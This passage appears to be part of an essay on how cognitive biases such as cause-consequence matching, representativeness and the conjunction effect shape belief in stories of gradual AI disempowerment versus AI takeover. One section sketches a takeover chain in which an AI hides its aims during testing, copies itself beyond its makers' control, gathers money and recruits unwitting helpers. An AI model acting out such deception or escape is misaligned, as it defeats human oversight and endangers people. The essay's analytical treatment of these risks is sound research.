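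LeBoeuf and Norton (2010), in *Consequence-Cause Matching*, tested whether people hold to this expectation even when the size of the outcome has no bearing on the cause. Students read about Adam, whose computer crashed the day before a major paper was due. In one version, his professor refused an extension, and Adam failed the class, could not graduate and lost a job offer. In the other, the professor granted the extension and everything went as planned. The crash was the same in both versions, yet students who read that Adam had lost the job offer were more likely to blame a worldwide virus and less likely to blame a badly installed cooling fan.

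The same pattern appeared with other events. In the zoo example, every animal caught the disease, but the keepers saved either most of them or only a few. The students then had to say which new arrival had brought it in.

| Event | Larger cause on offer | Chose it when the consequence was small | Chose it when the consequence was large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crash | A virus instead of a faulty fan | 56% | 73% |
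| Assassination of a fictional president | A conspiracy instead of a lone gunman | 54% | 76% |
| Assassination of John F. Kennedy | A conspiracy | 64% | 75% |
| Disease in a zoo | A bear instead of a rabbit | 20% | 36% |

The differences range from 11 to 22 percentage points, so most people would presumably have given the same answer either way. Most of the results only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and the Kennedy result narrowly missed it. Results this close to the threshold are weaker evidence than one might expect from how many there are.

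Other researchers have found the same tendency, however. McCauley and Jacques reported in 1979 that people blame conspiracies more often for successful assassinations than for failed ones. That could be sensible, since a conspiracy may be more likely to succeed than a lone gunman. LeBoeuf and Norton ruled out this explanation by having the fictional president die in both versions and varying only whether a world war followed. In *A major event has a major cause*, Leman and Cinnirella (2007) gave 64 people a story about a president who was either assassinated or merely attacked. They presented the results as evidence that people use the rule of thumb in the paper's title when they reason about conspiracy theories. *The role of cognitive biases in conspiracy beliefs* (Gagliardi, 2023) lists the same bias among those that conspiracy believers are more prone to. But LeBoeuf and Norton found it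 in students they had not chosen for such beliefs, so it may also affect people who read about AI and aren't drawn to conspiracy theories.

Readers who expect a large outcome to have a large cause find one in a takeover story, where an immensely powerful system destroys a civilisation. The gradual failure story fits this expectation less well because civilisation is lost through ordinary decisions, such as firms buying office supplies more cheaply and officials seeking help with a budget.

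LeBoeuf and Norton also found some evidence that people expect bad outcomes to have bad causes. In another experiment, with only 40 participants, they described a man called Steve who argued with his wife, felt sorry, stopped to buy her flowers and reached work 25 minutes late. When Steve lost his job for being late, 75 per cent of participants chose the argument as the main reason for his lateness. When a meeting had been postponed and he was promised a promotion, only 40 per cent did. Somebody has a good reason for each of the first six steps in the gradual story, which may make the disaster at the end harder to believe. Some takeover stories have this problem too. The paperclip maximiser, for example, starts with a harmless goal.

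In most of these experiments people had to choose a cause, whereas a reader of an AI story is given one and must decide whether to believe it. LeBoeuf and Norton came closest to this when they told 540 people both what had happened to Adam and what a technician had found wrong with his computer. Participants rated their confidence in the technician's explanation from 1 to 7, averaging 4.67 when the size of the cause matched the consequence and 4.41 when it did not. The difference was small and narrowly missed statistical significance. If readers of AI stories react similarly, the mismatch between procurement and catastrophe will make the gradual story less believable, but probably not by much. However, the mismatch in the AI story is far greater, and we can't infer how people would react to the loss of a civilisation from how they reacted to Adam losing a job offer.

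#### Readers who supply their own culprit

People who reject a small cause may look for a larger one. In *The Psychological Origins of Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, Vonasch, Dore and Felicite (2022) ran two experiments with 577 people and found that conspiracy theories about invented events were most believable when a big event had a small official explanation. On a page about the research, Dore attributes this to disbelief in the official cause and reports the same pattern among popular conspiracy theories on Reddit.

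A reader could therefore accept the ending of the gradual failure story but imagine a different cause, such as a few technology executives who planned the whole thing rather than thousands of managers trying to save money. A survey that asked only whether humans might lose control would count this reader as persuaded, even though they believed a different story.

PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on five experiments with 2,254 participants in which people favoured conspiratorial explanations for events that had been unlikely to happen. An event's improbability, rather than its size, may be what drives people to conspiracy theories. If so, the gradual story might discourage readers from inventing a plot, because its writers try to show that each step was to be expected given the others, and a reader who agrees has no improbable event left to explain.

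#### How large is the cause?

The cause in the gradual story seems small only under some descriptions. "Firms let software buy their supplies" sounds trivial, but the same process can be described as "machines replace human labour throughout the world economy". Kulveit and colleagues write mostly at the larger scale, about economies, states and cultures that no longer need people. A reader who remembers their account in those terms may see no mismatch between cause and outcome. The more a writer dwells on everyday details such as hiring freezes and AI-written emails, the smaller the cause will look.

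Having many causes may also make a story of gradual failure feel more likely. Lim and Oppenheimer, in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people are most satisfied by an explanation that is as complex as the event it explains. The end of human influence over the future is a very complex event, so by this standard many interacting causes would explain it more satisfyingly than one machine with one goal.

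Writers can also weaken the expectation itself. LeBoeuf and Norton showed some students a clip from *The Simpsons* in which a character travels into the past and his small actions there have huge effects in the present. Afterwards, 44 per cent of these students blamed the virus for Adam's disastrous crash, compared with 59 per cent of those who had watched an unrelated clip. That difference was not statistically significant, but the clip did significantly reduce the share who wanted to spend a million-dollar university grant on virus protection instead of scholarships, from 40 to 22 per cent. Kasirzadeh's comparison with climate change, in which each emission seems minor, might prepare readers in the same way.

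The mood of a story could have the opposite effect. LeBoeuf and Norton argue that people match the size of causes to the size of consequences partly because they want the world to seem predictable. Among students who had first written about a time when life surprised them, 44 per cent blamed the virus when the crash had large consequences and 20 per cent when it had small ones. Among those who had written about a time when life went as expected, the figures were 43 and 41 per cent, so there was almost no matching. A story about people losing control of their future may make the world feel unpredictable, and so make readers keener to find a cause as large as the consequences. The groups were small, and no one in the experiment read about AI, so this is only a possibility.

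### Takeover stories and films

Takeover stories also resemble science-fiction films. Tversky and Kahneman's distinction between a prototype and a typical case helps explain what effect this might have. They suggest that New York is the prototype of an American city, but that people asked for a typical one are more likely to pick Cincinnati. A machine uprising is similarly the prototype of an AI catastrophe, since it comes to mind first, whether or not real catastrophes would look like it.

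Tversky and Kahneman cite research in which people learned and recalled prototypes better than examples that were more common but less representative, and sometimes "recognised" a prototype that nobody had shown them. A takeover story might benefit from this, because readers already know its outline and can fill in details the writer left out. But the research concerned categories and patterns, and people may remember whole narratives differently.

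The same resemblance could also lead readers to dismiss the story as a film plot rather than a forecast, because almost every machine uprising they have come across was in a film. But appearing in films is a poor guide to whether events could happen. Films also show epidemics and nuclear wars, and few people conclude that those are impossible.

Recent politics provides some evidence that a story can sound like a film and still have influence. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers, notes that takeover scenarios may sound like blockbuster plots but increasingly shape policy. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. The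 resemblance to films may not have helped, since well-known scientists had signed the statement and politicians may have trusted them without picturing any particular scenario.

Bareis and colleagues are critical of these scenarios and think their drastic framing attracts media attention and divides the public. Some critics also regard the idea of AI beyond human control as scientifically unfounded. That objection is about evidence, so it would apply equally to a takeover story that resembled no film. To separate this objection from the effect of resembling a film, a researcher could describe the same takeover with and without cinematic details, such as armed robots, and ask readers how well they remember it and how much they believe it.

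### Is representativeness too vague?

So far, representativeness has given reasons to expect readers both to believe the gradual failure story and to doubt it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected to this flexibility. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he complains that rules of thumb such as representativeness "at once explain too little and too much". They explain too little because nobody has specified when people use them or how they work. They explain too much because a researcher can fit one of them to almost any result afterwards. If people neglect base rates, the researcher credits representativeness. If people rely on base rates too heavily, the researcher can credit a different rule of thumb, anchoring, and say that they started from the base rate and adjusted too little.

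Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness needs no prior definition because researchers can measure it. In their 1973 experiment about a student called Tom W., 65 people read a sketch of an orderly, unsociable young man with a taste for science fiction. They ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical graduate student in each. A separate group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them, and a third group estimated how many students each field had. The likelihood rankings were almost identical to the resemblance rankings, with a correlation of 0.97, but their correlation with the estimated sizes of the fields was −0.65. More than 95 per cent of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and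 education had about three times as many students.

Kahneman and Tversky added that much good psychology would fail Gigerenzer's test. The Gestalt rules of perception, for example, usefully describe how people group similar shapes, even though they do not predict the grouping in every picture. Gigerenzer replied that a theory can fail by being indeterminate as well as by being wrong, and that an indeterminate theory may be worse because nobody can disprove or improve it. Collins goes through the exchange point by point in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* and sides with Kahneman and Tversky on much of it, but considers this Gigerenzer's strongest argument.

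Kahneman and Tversky's answer is good enough for single steps. A researcher could repeat the Tom W. experiment with the seven steps of the gradual failure story. One group would rank the steps by how closely each resembles what companies and governments already do, another by how likely each is, and a third by how often comparable things have happened. If the second premise is right, the likelihood ranking will follow resemblance more closely than frequency. The researcher would need to add some events for which resemblance and frequency differ. For example, automated share trading is common but may look strange to people outside finance, and ministers rarely resign on principle, though the idea is familiar.

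Gigerenzer's objection holds for the story as a whole, because someone could explain readers' belief by the familiar steps or their disbelief by the small causes. Researchers can't use representativeness to make a definite prediction until they measure both kinds of resemblance and how much weight readers give to each. The result could undermine the claim about gradual failure, which assumes that more familiar stories are more believable. If readers care a great deal about whether the cause is large enough for the outcome, making every step more ordinary could make the steps more believable but the ending less so.

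## Conjunction effects: why a chain of believable steps can feel likelier than it is

The third premise of the claim is that belief in the steps of a gradual failure story carries over to the whole story. A reader can be confident of each step and still have good reason to doubt the whole story, because it comes true only if every step does. People often allow too little for this, and sometimes rate a detailed story as likelier than one of its own parts, which psychologists call the conjunction effect. This effect might make a gradual failure story seem likelier than it is, because the story consists of many steps that each sound likely.

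### The arithmetic of a chain

The conjunction rule is that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Every future in which firms let AI hire staff and officials let AI draft budgets is also a future in which officials let AI draft budgets, so the pair cannot be more probable than the budgets alone. The chain rule gives the exact figure:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

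The last term is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of B if A has already happened. In a longer story, each further step multiplies the total by the probability of that step given all the steps before it. Step plausibility is the everyday counterpart of conditional probability, since it also takes the earlier events as given.

Suppose a reader gives each of the seven steps in the example a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48, so this reader should think the story is slightly more likely to stop partway than to reach its end. A second reader also gives each of the first six steps 0.9, but gives only 0.3 to the last one, in which votes and purchases no longer change what happens. For this reader, the probability of the first six steps together is about 0.53, and the probability of the whole story is about 0.16.

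Each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier steps, because the steps depend on each other. Rival firms can copy an AI purchasing system only if some firm has bought one. If the first step has a probability of 0.5, and rivals follow nine times in ten when it happens and never when it doesn't, the second step has an overall probability of 0.45. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.45 gives 0.225, but the probability of both steps is 0.45, because the second never happens without the first. Unconditional figures can also give too high an answer. Falling wages might make voters so angry that officials keep AI away from the budget. If AI-drafted budgets have a probability of 0.6 overall but only 0.4 once wages have fallen, multiplying by 0.6 overstates the probability of both.

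Few people do these sums while reading an article. They might instead average their impressions of the steps. The second reader would then arrive at about 0.81 instead of 0.16, because the six strong steps would offset the weak one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, suggest that averaging may explain some mistakes of this kind, particularly when people receive the probabilities as numbers. But it cannot explain all of them. They told 96 Stanford students about Peter, a runner whose best mile that season had taken 4 minutes 6 seconds. Almost half the students thought he was more likely to run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one alone. Averaging cannot produce that answer, because the average of two numbers is never higher than both.

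### Linda and the forecasters

The best-known problem in the 1983 paper describes Linda, an outspoken and very bright single woman of 31. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second answer, which breaks the conjunction rule because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

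They attribute the mistake to representativeness: Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When they left out the sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. With the sketch, the mistake was hard to remove. They showed 58 students an argument based on the rule and another based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, and 65 per cent found the argument from resemblance more convincing. When 60 students chose which statement to bet on for a possible $10, 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the share who made the mistake was lower, at 36 per cent.

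Each step in a story of gradual failure is supposed to help bring about the next, whereas Linda's feminism does not cause her to work in a bank. Another problem tested the effect of such a causal link, using Mr F., a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In a second version, the extra detail was that a different man, Mr G., was over 55. This was just as likely to be true but no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the share of mistakes fell to 29 per cent.

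Three further problems were about the future. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause. A group of 245 students judged the flood problem in the table below. Another 115 people, most of them professional analysts, judged the diplomatic problem at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. The table gives geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect ordinary averages.

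| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The flood without an earthquake could also occur anywhere in North America, which makes the higher figure for California even harder to defend.

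Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely the two are together. If Russia had invaded Poland, a break in relations would have been quite likely. On their account, that high figure comes to mind and pulls up people's estimate of both events happening, even though they aren't deliberately answering the easier question. A story of gradual AI failure can lead readers to make the same mistake at every step. It seems natural that governments will listen less to their citizens once tax revenue comes mainly from AI profits, and a reader who agrees may not go back and ask how likely that shift in revenue was.

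The size of the effect matters for the third premise. The forecasters who read about Poland gave a probability more than three times as high as the others did, but it was still below half of one per cent. The added cause made the outcome seem less unlikely, but it did not lead them to expect it. The paper also warns that its problems were designed to produce mistakes, so the percentages do not show how often people make them in ordinary life.

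A reader can overrate a story without breaking the conjunction rule. Someone who gives each of the seven steps 0.9 and the whole story 0.7 has rated the story below every step, as the rule requires, but the chain rule allows only 0.48. Tversky and Kahneman report that in earlier experiments testing people against the chain rule, including Maya Bar-Hillel's in 1973, people generally rated a combination of events higher than the product of the probabilities they had given for its parts. This finding bears more directly on the third premise than Linda does, because it concerns how much people underestimate the doubt that accumulates across the steps.

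### Spelling out an event

Writers can also raise an estimate by describing the same event in more detail, without adding conditions. "Humans lose control of their future" covers the same possibilities as "Humans lose control of their future through the economy, through government, through culture or in some other way," so the two should have the same probability. According to *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can judge the same event differently when it is described differently. Spelling out the possibilities, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, raises the judged probability. The theory also predicts a smaller effect when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities.

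*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, summarises research in which breaking an event down into specific possibilities generally made it seem more likely, while breaking down its alternatives made it seem less likely. An article can therefore change readers' estimates of how likely disempowerment is without offering new evidence. Describing three routes to disempowerment and mentioning only briefly that society might adapt is likely to raise those estimates, while describing how courts, trade unions and rival states could each restore human control should lower them.

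But *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found across six studies that unpacking an event can often make it seem less likely, especially when people would easily have thought of the details themselves. The longer description is harder to process, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. This could be a particular problem for gradual failure stories, because most readers have already thought of job losses and fabricated news. A long account of these may take more effort to read without giving readers any more reason to believe the story. The link between tax revenue and representation is less familiar and may gain more from a full description.

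Unpacking an outcome into more alternative routes cannot make it less probable, whereas adding required steps to a story cannot make the story more probable. The two kinds of detail can look alike. For example, "Firms, ministries and newspapers hand their decisions to AI" might list places where the trouble could start or things that must all happen. Readers need to notice which is meant to know whether the extra detail should raise or lower their estimate.

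### What people mean by "probable"

Gigerenzer and other critics doubt that the Linda problem reveals a mistake. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that "probable" has many everyday meanings and that people sensibly choose one that makes the question worth asking. The sketch of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were only about the logic of "and", so people assume the question is about something else, such as which description of her is more credible.

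To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the German word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Of the 15 who had broken the rule, 12 gave no mathematical explanation. In a second study, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each category. Because they had already used the sketch to judge resemblance, they had less reason to think the next question was about resemblance too, and the share who broke the rule fell from 88 to 59 per cent. Among students who had to think aloud, it fell from 82 to 27 per cent.

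This objection fits Derbyshire and colleagues' finding that people gave much the same answers when asked for "plausible" values as for "probable" ones. Someone who tells a pollster that gradual disempowerment is "likely" may mean that it makes sense as a story, and adding detail can help a story make sense without breaking any rule of probability.

Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the objection and designed a bet that did not use the word. Players chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Red-green-red-red-red is a better choice than green-red-green-red-red-red, because the longer sequence contains the shorter one and cannot win without it. Even so, 65 per cent of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, which has a higher share of green and so looks more like the die. Hertwig and Gigerenzer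 reply that the players may have thought only the number of each colour mattered, not the order. On that reading the longer sequence is the better bet, with a probability of about 0.08 against 0.04.

Readers might also misunderstand "and". Several commenters on *Conjunction Fallacy*, a blog post by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggested that people hear "an invasion and a break in relations" as "a break in relations if there is an invasion". The 1983 paper contains a partial test. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey both were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Those who broke the conjunction rule gave an average of 45 per cent. Another group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave 59 per cent. If the first group had been answering the "if" question, the two figures should have been about the same.

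The dispute over what people mean by words like "probable" matters a great deal for judging whether readers are irrational, but much less for the third premise. That premise is about whether belief in the steps spreads to the story, and it has spread if a reader finds the whole story credible because its parts are credible, whatever the reader means by "probable". The dispute matters more for using survey results, because a researcher who reports that 40 per cent of people consider a scenario likely cannot assume that those people would bet on it.

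### Counting cases instead

The effect often shrinks when people estimate numbers of cases. In the health survey problem, 65 per cent of students broke the conjunction rule when they estimated percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked other students how many of 100 men had had a heart attack, and how many both were over 55 and had had one, and 25 per cent broke the rule. The figure fell to 11 per cent when the students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found a larger change with Linda. None of 20 students broke the rule when they estimated how many of 200 women like her fitted each description, and 3 of 23 did in a further test.

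Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that counting helps people notice that one group is part of another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think most of the effect comes from the change in wording, because "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable". They told 24 students that Linda had been picked at random from 200 similar women but still asked for probabilities, and 16 broke the conjunction rule. When they asked for frequencies without stating the size of the group, only 4 of 25 did.

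A similar method could help readers of the seven-step story. They could imagine 100 worlds like ours and estimate how many have firms that let AI agents buy supplies and hire staff. If the answer is 90, they would then estimate how many of those 90 worlds also have rival firms that follow. With the first reader's figures, the number of worlds falls to 81, then 73, and eventually 48. Readers can see how the small losses add up, which they can't in an ordinary telling of the story.

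However, readers normally meet one story at a time, and counting helps less when people have nothing to compare. In an experiment that Collins describes, Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda and estimate how many were bank tellers, how many were feminist bank tellers, or both. Of the 36 students who estimated both numbers, 64 per cent obeyed the conjunction rule. Two other groups, of 33 and 31 students, each estimated only one of the numbers, and the estimates for feminist bank tellers were significantly higher. Gigerenzer answered that nobody in those two groups had contradicted themselves, since nobody had judged both. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to rejecting a drug trial because no patient had taken both drugs. Their comparison is good if the aim is to find out how added detail affects belief, but it leaves open whether any particular person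 reasoned badly.

#### A joint experiment by opponents

Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman then tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" at a party need not be both. He expected the effect to disappear if the question said "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Each student judged only one of the descriptions in the table. The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as schoolteachers, each student also judged.

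| Description | One unrelated category | No unrelated category | Five unrelated categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Hertwig's wording removed the effect only when students judged a description on its own, a result neither man had predicted. Kahneman concluded that people are more likely to analyse an item's wording when they judge it alone, and to judge by resemblance when they compare it with others. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers and hardly changed the one for his own phrase, so a researcher may be able to make the effect appear or vanish by choosing what else to ask. The description of a second character, James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family, produced no effect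 in the first experiment with any wording.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated part of this work with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They again found the effect for Linda but not for James, and found no support for the idea that people misread "and". FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as mixed. The effect is real, but adding a fitting detail does not always produce it.

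Someone who reads a single article about gradual disempowerment is more like the students who judged one description alone. A survey respondent who rates gradual disempowerment alongside a takeover, a pandemic and a nuclear war is comparing scenarios. If Kahneman is right, the respondent is more likely than the reader to judge by resemblance, so such surveys might find a stronger conjunction effect than ordinary reading produces.

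### Details that tell readers something new

Added detail can also raise an estimate for a good reason. A forecaster in 1982 might not have thought of any event that would make Washington and Moscow suspend relations. After reading "a Russian invasion of Poland", a sensible forecaster who saw it as a real danger would have raised their estimate of a break. Tversky and Kahneman describe the Californian earthquake as a reminder of how a great flood could happen. They also suspect that mentioning a rise in the oil price had a comparatively small effect because anyone who thinks about a large drop in oil consumption will think of a price rise anyway.

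This makes the forecasters look less foolish, but the two sets of estimates still cannot both be right. Both groups were judging the same year, and a break in relations for any reason was at least as likely as a break that came with an invasion. If the group who read about Poland judged well, the other group had overlooked an important way a break could happen and put its chance much too low.

The same distinction applies to a reader of the seven-step story. Before reading it, she puts the chance that humans permanently lose their influence at 5 per cent. The story makes her think for the first time about what happens to democracy when a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes. She raises her estimate of the ending to 12 per cent and gives the story's particular sequence 8 per cent. Nothing is wrong with this, because the ending could also come about in other ways. It would be a mistake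 to give the sequence 15 per cent and the ending 12.

A rise in belief after reading a gradual failure story is weak evidence of a conjunction effect, because the reader may have learned something from the story or may only have been persuaded by how well it fits together. Asking her how likely the ending is, as well as how likely the whole story is, would help distinguish the two. But seeing both questions might lead her to correct her answer, as many of the students did when they could compare "bank teller" with "feminist bank teller".

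### When multiplication makes the answer too low

Someone who knows about the conjunction effect may overcorrect by giving each step too low a probability. In a long chain, small changes to each step's probability greatly change the result. If each of the seven steps has a probability of 0.98, the whole story has a probability of 0.87. At 0.9 per step the story's probability is 0.48, and at 0.7 it is 0.08. Few people could explain why they chose 0.9 over 0.98 for a step such as "rival firms follow to cut costs", and many would choose the lower number because it sounds more modest. Doing this for all seven steps is enough to turn a probable story into an improbable one.

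Whoever counts the steps also chooses how many there are. "Officials let AI draft rules and budgets" can become three steps: ministries buy the software, they try it on minor budgets, and they extend it to major ones. A reader who gives each of these a probability of 0.9 has lowered the probability of the original step from 0.9 to about 0.73 without any new evidence. A critic could make almost any forecast look very unlikely this way, including a forecast that little will change.

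People may also forget to update their estimates after each step. By the sixth step, in which governments give up on reversing course, the reader should be imagining a world in which firms, their rivals, tax authorities, officials and the public have all come to depend on AI. In that world, whatever might have stopped the process has already failed several times, which suggests that it will fail again. A reader who judges the sixth step by today's governments will probably underestimate its probability. Judging a step "given everything before it" takes effort, and more of it with each step.

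Even correctly multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives only the probability of the story as told. Some of the steps may not be necessary. People might keep getting their news from human journalists, so that the fifth step never happens, and still find that their votes had stopped mattering. The steps could also happen in a different order, with governments adopting AI before most firms do. Writers who present a detailed scenario usually mean that something like it could happen, which is more probable than the exact sequence.

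Entirely different routes can also lead to the same ending. Suppose the seven-step story has a probability of 0.16 and four other routes have a probability of 0.05 each. If no two of them can happen together, the probability of the ending is 0.36, more than twice that of the story, though none of the four would persuade many people by itself. Tversky and Kahneman, again citing Bar-Hillel, warn that thinking in scenarios favours an outcome that a series of likely steps would produce over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. They contrast a plan's success, which requires everything to go right, with its failure, which requires only one of many possible faults.

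A person can therefore overestimate the probability of one vivid account of how humans lose control while underestimating the probability that they lose control at all. Showing that the account is improbable would correct the first mistake but might well make the second worse. It would be better to estimate the probability of losing control separately, considering other ways it could happen, and check that this estimate is no lower than the one for the account.

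### Takeover stories are chains too

The conjunction effect favours gradual stories only if it raises belief in them more than in takeover stories. Takeover stories usually have several steps too. An AI system might hide its aims during testing, copy itself to computers its makers do not control, obtain money, recruit people who do not know whom they are working for, and finally disable anyone who could stop it. Each step helps to explain the next but also makes the complete story less probable.

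The largest effect among the three forecasts was for a sudden event, an invasion followed by a diplomatic break, where the estimate rose by a factor of 3.4. That forecast resembles a takeover story, with an aggressor and a date. The oil forecast, in which prices rise and people use less oil, is closer to the economic processes in a gradual story, and its estimate rose by a factor of about 1.6. But the earthquake and flood were also sudden, and they raised the estimate by a factor of only 1.4. The three problems differ in too many ways to show whether sudden or gradual causes have a larger effect, but they don't support the idea that the effect is specific to gradual stories.

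In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman tested how adding a motive affects how likely an event seems. Students read about Mr P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. Some judged how likely it was that he had killed one of his employees, and others how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The second group ranked the killing as more likely, although a killing for that one reason cannot be more probable than a killing for any reason. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that adding a cause tends to raise an estimate when the cause explains the event well, seems fairly likely itself and would not have occurred to people immediately.

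Gradual stories do well on the first two conditions. Lower costs explain why firms would replace their purchasing staff, and nobody doubts that firms want lower costs. But these stories often fail the third condition, because most readers would have thought of lower costs themselves. Takeover stories meet the third condition more often because their causes are less obvious. It may not occur to a reader that a system could behave well during testing because it wants its makers to release it, which would explain how a dangerous system could get past careful engineers. But this detail makes the story seem likelier only to readers who think an AI system could want anything, which many people doubt.

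How likely a story seems also depends on how well its details fit together. Students read about Bill, an unimaginative and generally lifeless man of 34. They judged him less likely to both play jazz and be bored by music than to do either alone, because the two hardly go together. The fourth and seventh steps of the gradual story clash more mildly, over whether voters still have influence. A takeover story can also contain a clash, for instance if a system that can outwit every government needs several years of secret preparation.

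Most of these problems added one detail to one outcome, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a fifth or sixth detail. Each new step might make the story seem more coherent, or the added length might make it harder to process and so less believable, as Redden and Frederick's results suggest. A fair comparison would give a gradual story and a takeover story the same number of steps and the same ending, and have separate groups judge the ending alone, the ending with one step before it, and the ending with all the steps. If belief rose with each added step in the gradual story but not in the takeover story, the conjunction effect would favour gradual stories after all.

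## Why readers accept each step and reject the conclusion

The conjunction effect would make readers believe a gradual failure story too easily, but some of the best-informed readers have been sceptical instead. When the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* was presented on the forum LessWrong, the first commenter agreed that societies probably look after people partly because they rely on human labour and thought, and that AI could therefore lead to a frightening concentration of power. But the commenter did not see how it would leave every human powerless, and asked for one simple scenario "where each step feels plausible" that ends with AI systems in control instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. This reader accepts much of the first six steps in the example, but not the seventh.

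Some readers accept each step but reject the conclusion. For them, the claim's third premise, that belief in the steps carries over to the whole story, is false. Critics have given three main reasons for rejecting the conclusion, which apply to different steps.

### People would fight back

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment are unlikely to come true as written because hardly anyone in them resists.

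1. In these scenarios, every feedback loop makes the danger worse.
2. In real societies, people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, which can slow a process or reverse it.
3. Disruptive new technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance.
4. A society that slides into disempowerment without serious opposition is therefore implausible.

Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He also sees early signs of resistance to AI, such as hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He adds that people may act well before AI does what they expect it to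 do. Stories of gradual failure could therefore help prevent the failures they describe.

The objection is most damaging to the sixth step, in which governments drop attempts to reverse course. By then many people have lost their wages but can still vote. A reader may easily believe that a government would give up an expensive reform, but find it harder to believe that it would do so while millions of people demand the reform. Jedlička's first premise is too strong for some versions of the story, since some states in Christiano's version do slow AI down. But he is right that the storytellers say little about who resists and why they lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts the general point that responses can dampen a disruption, and that anyone who describes a feedback loop therefore has to establish its direction and strength for the system in question.

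One reply is that the story can hold even if the public resists, as long as the resistance fails. It failed in Jedlička's own examples, whose direct impact he describes as often short-lived. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that even dictators have had to keep people alive and productive, because people could rebel or not be there to do the work. By the third step of the example, a strike withdraws labour that few employers still need. This is a good reason to doubt that history will repeat itself, but it applies only once AI has replaced most workers, and resistance could succeed before then.

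A second reply concerns the decision to join a revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism persists, proposes that a person joins only if

β<sub>p</sub> × δ<sub>p</sub><sup>τ</sup> × w(p) × v(G) > λ × (L + κ)<sup>β</sup>

On the left, v(G) is how much she values what everyone would gain, and w(p) is how heavily she weighs the chance that the revolt succeeds and that her joining makes the difference. The first two terms reduce the gain further because it lies in the future. On the right, L is what she could lose, κ is the cost of taking part, and the exponent β adjusts for how strongly people feel losses of different sizes. The multiplier λ is about 2.25 because people weigh losses more than twice as heavily as gains.

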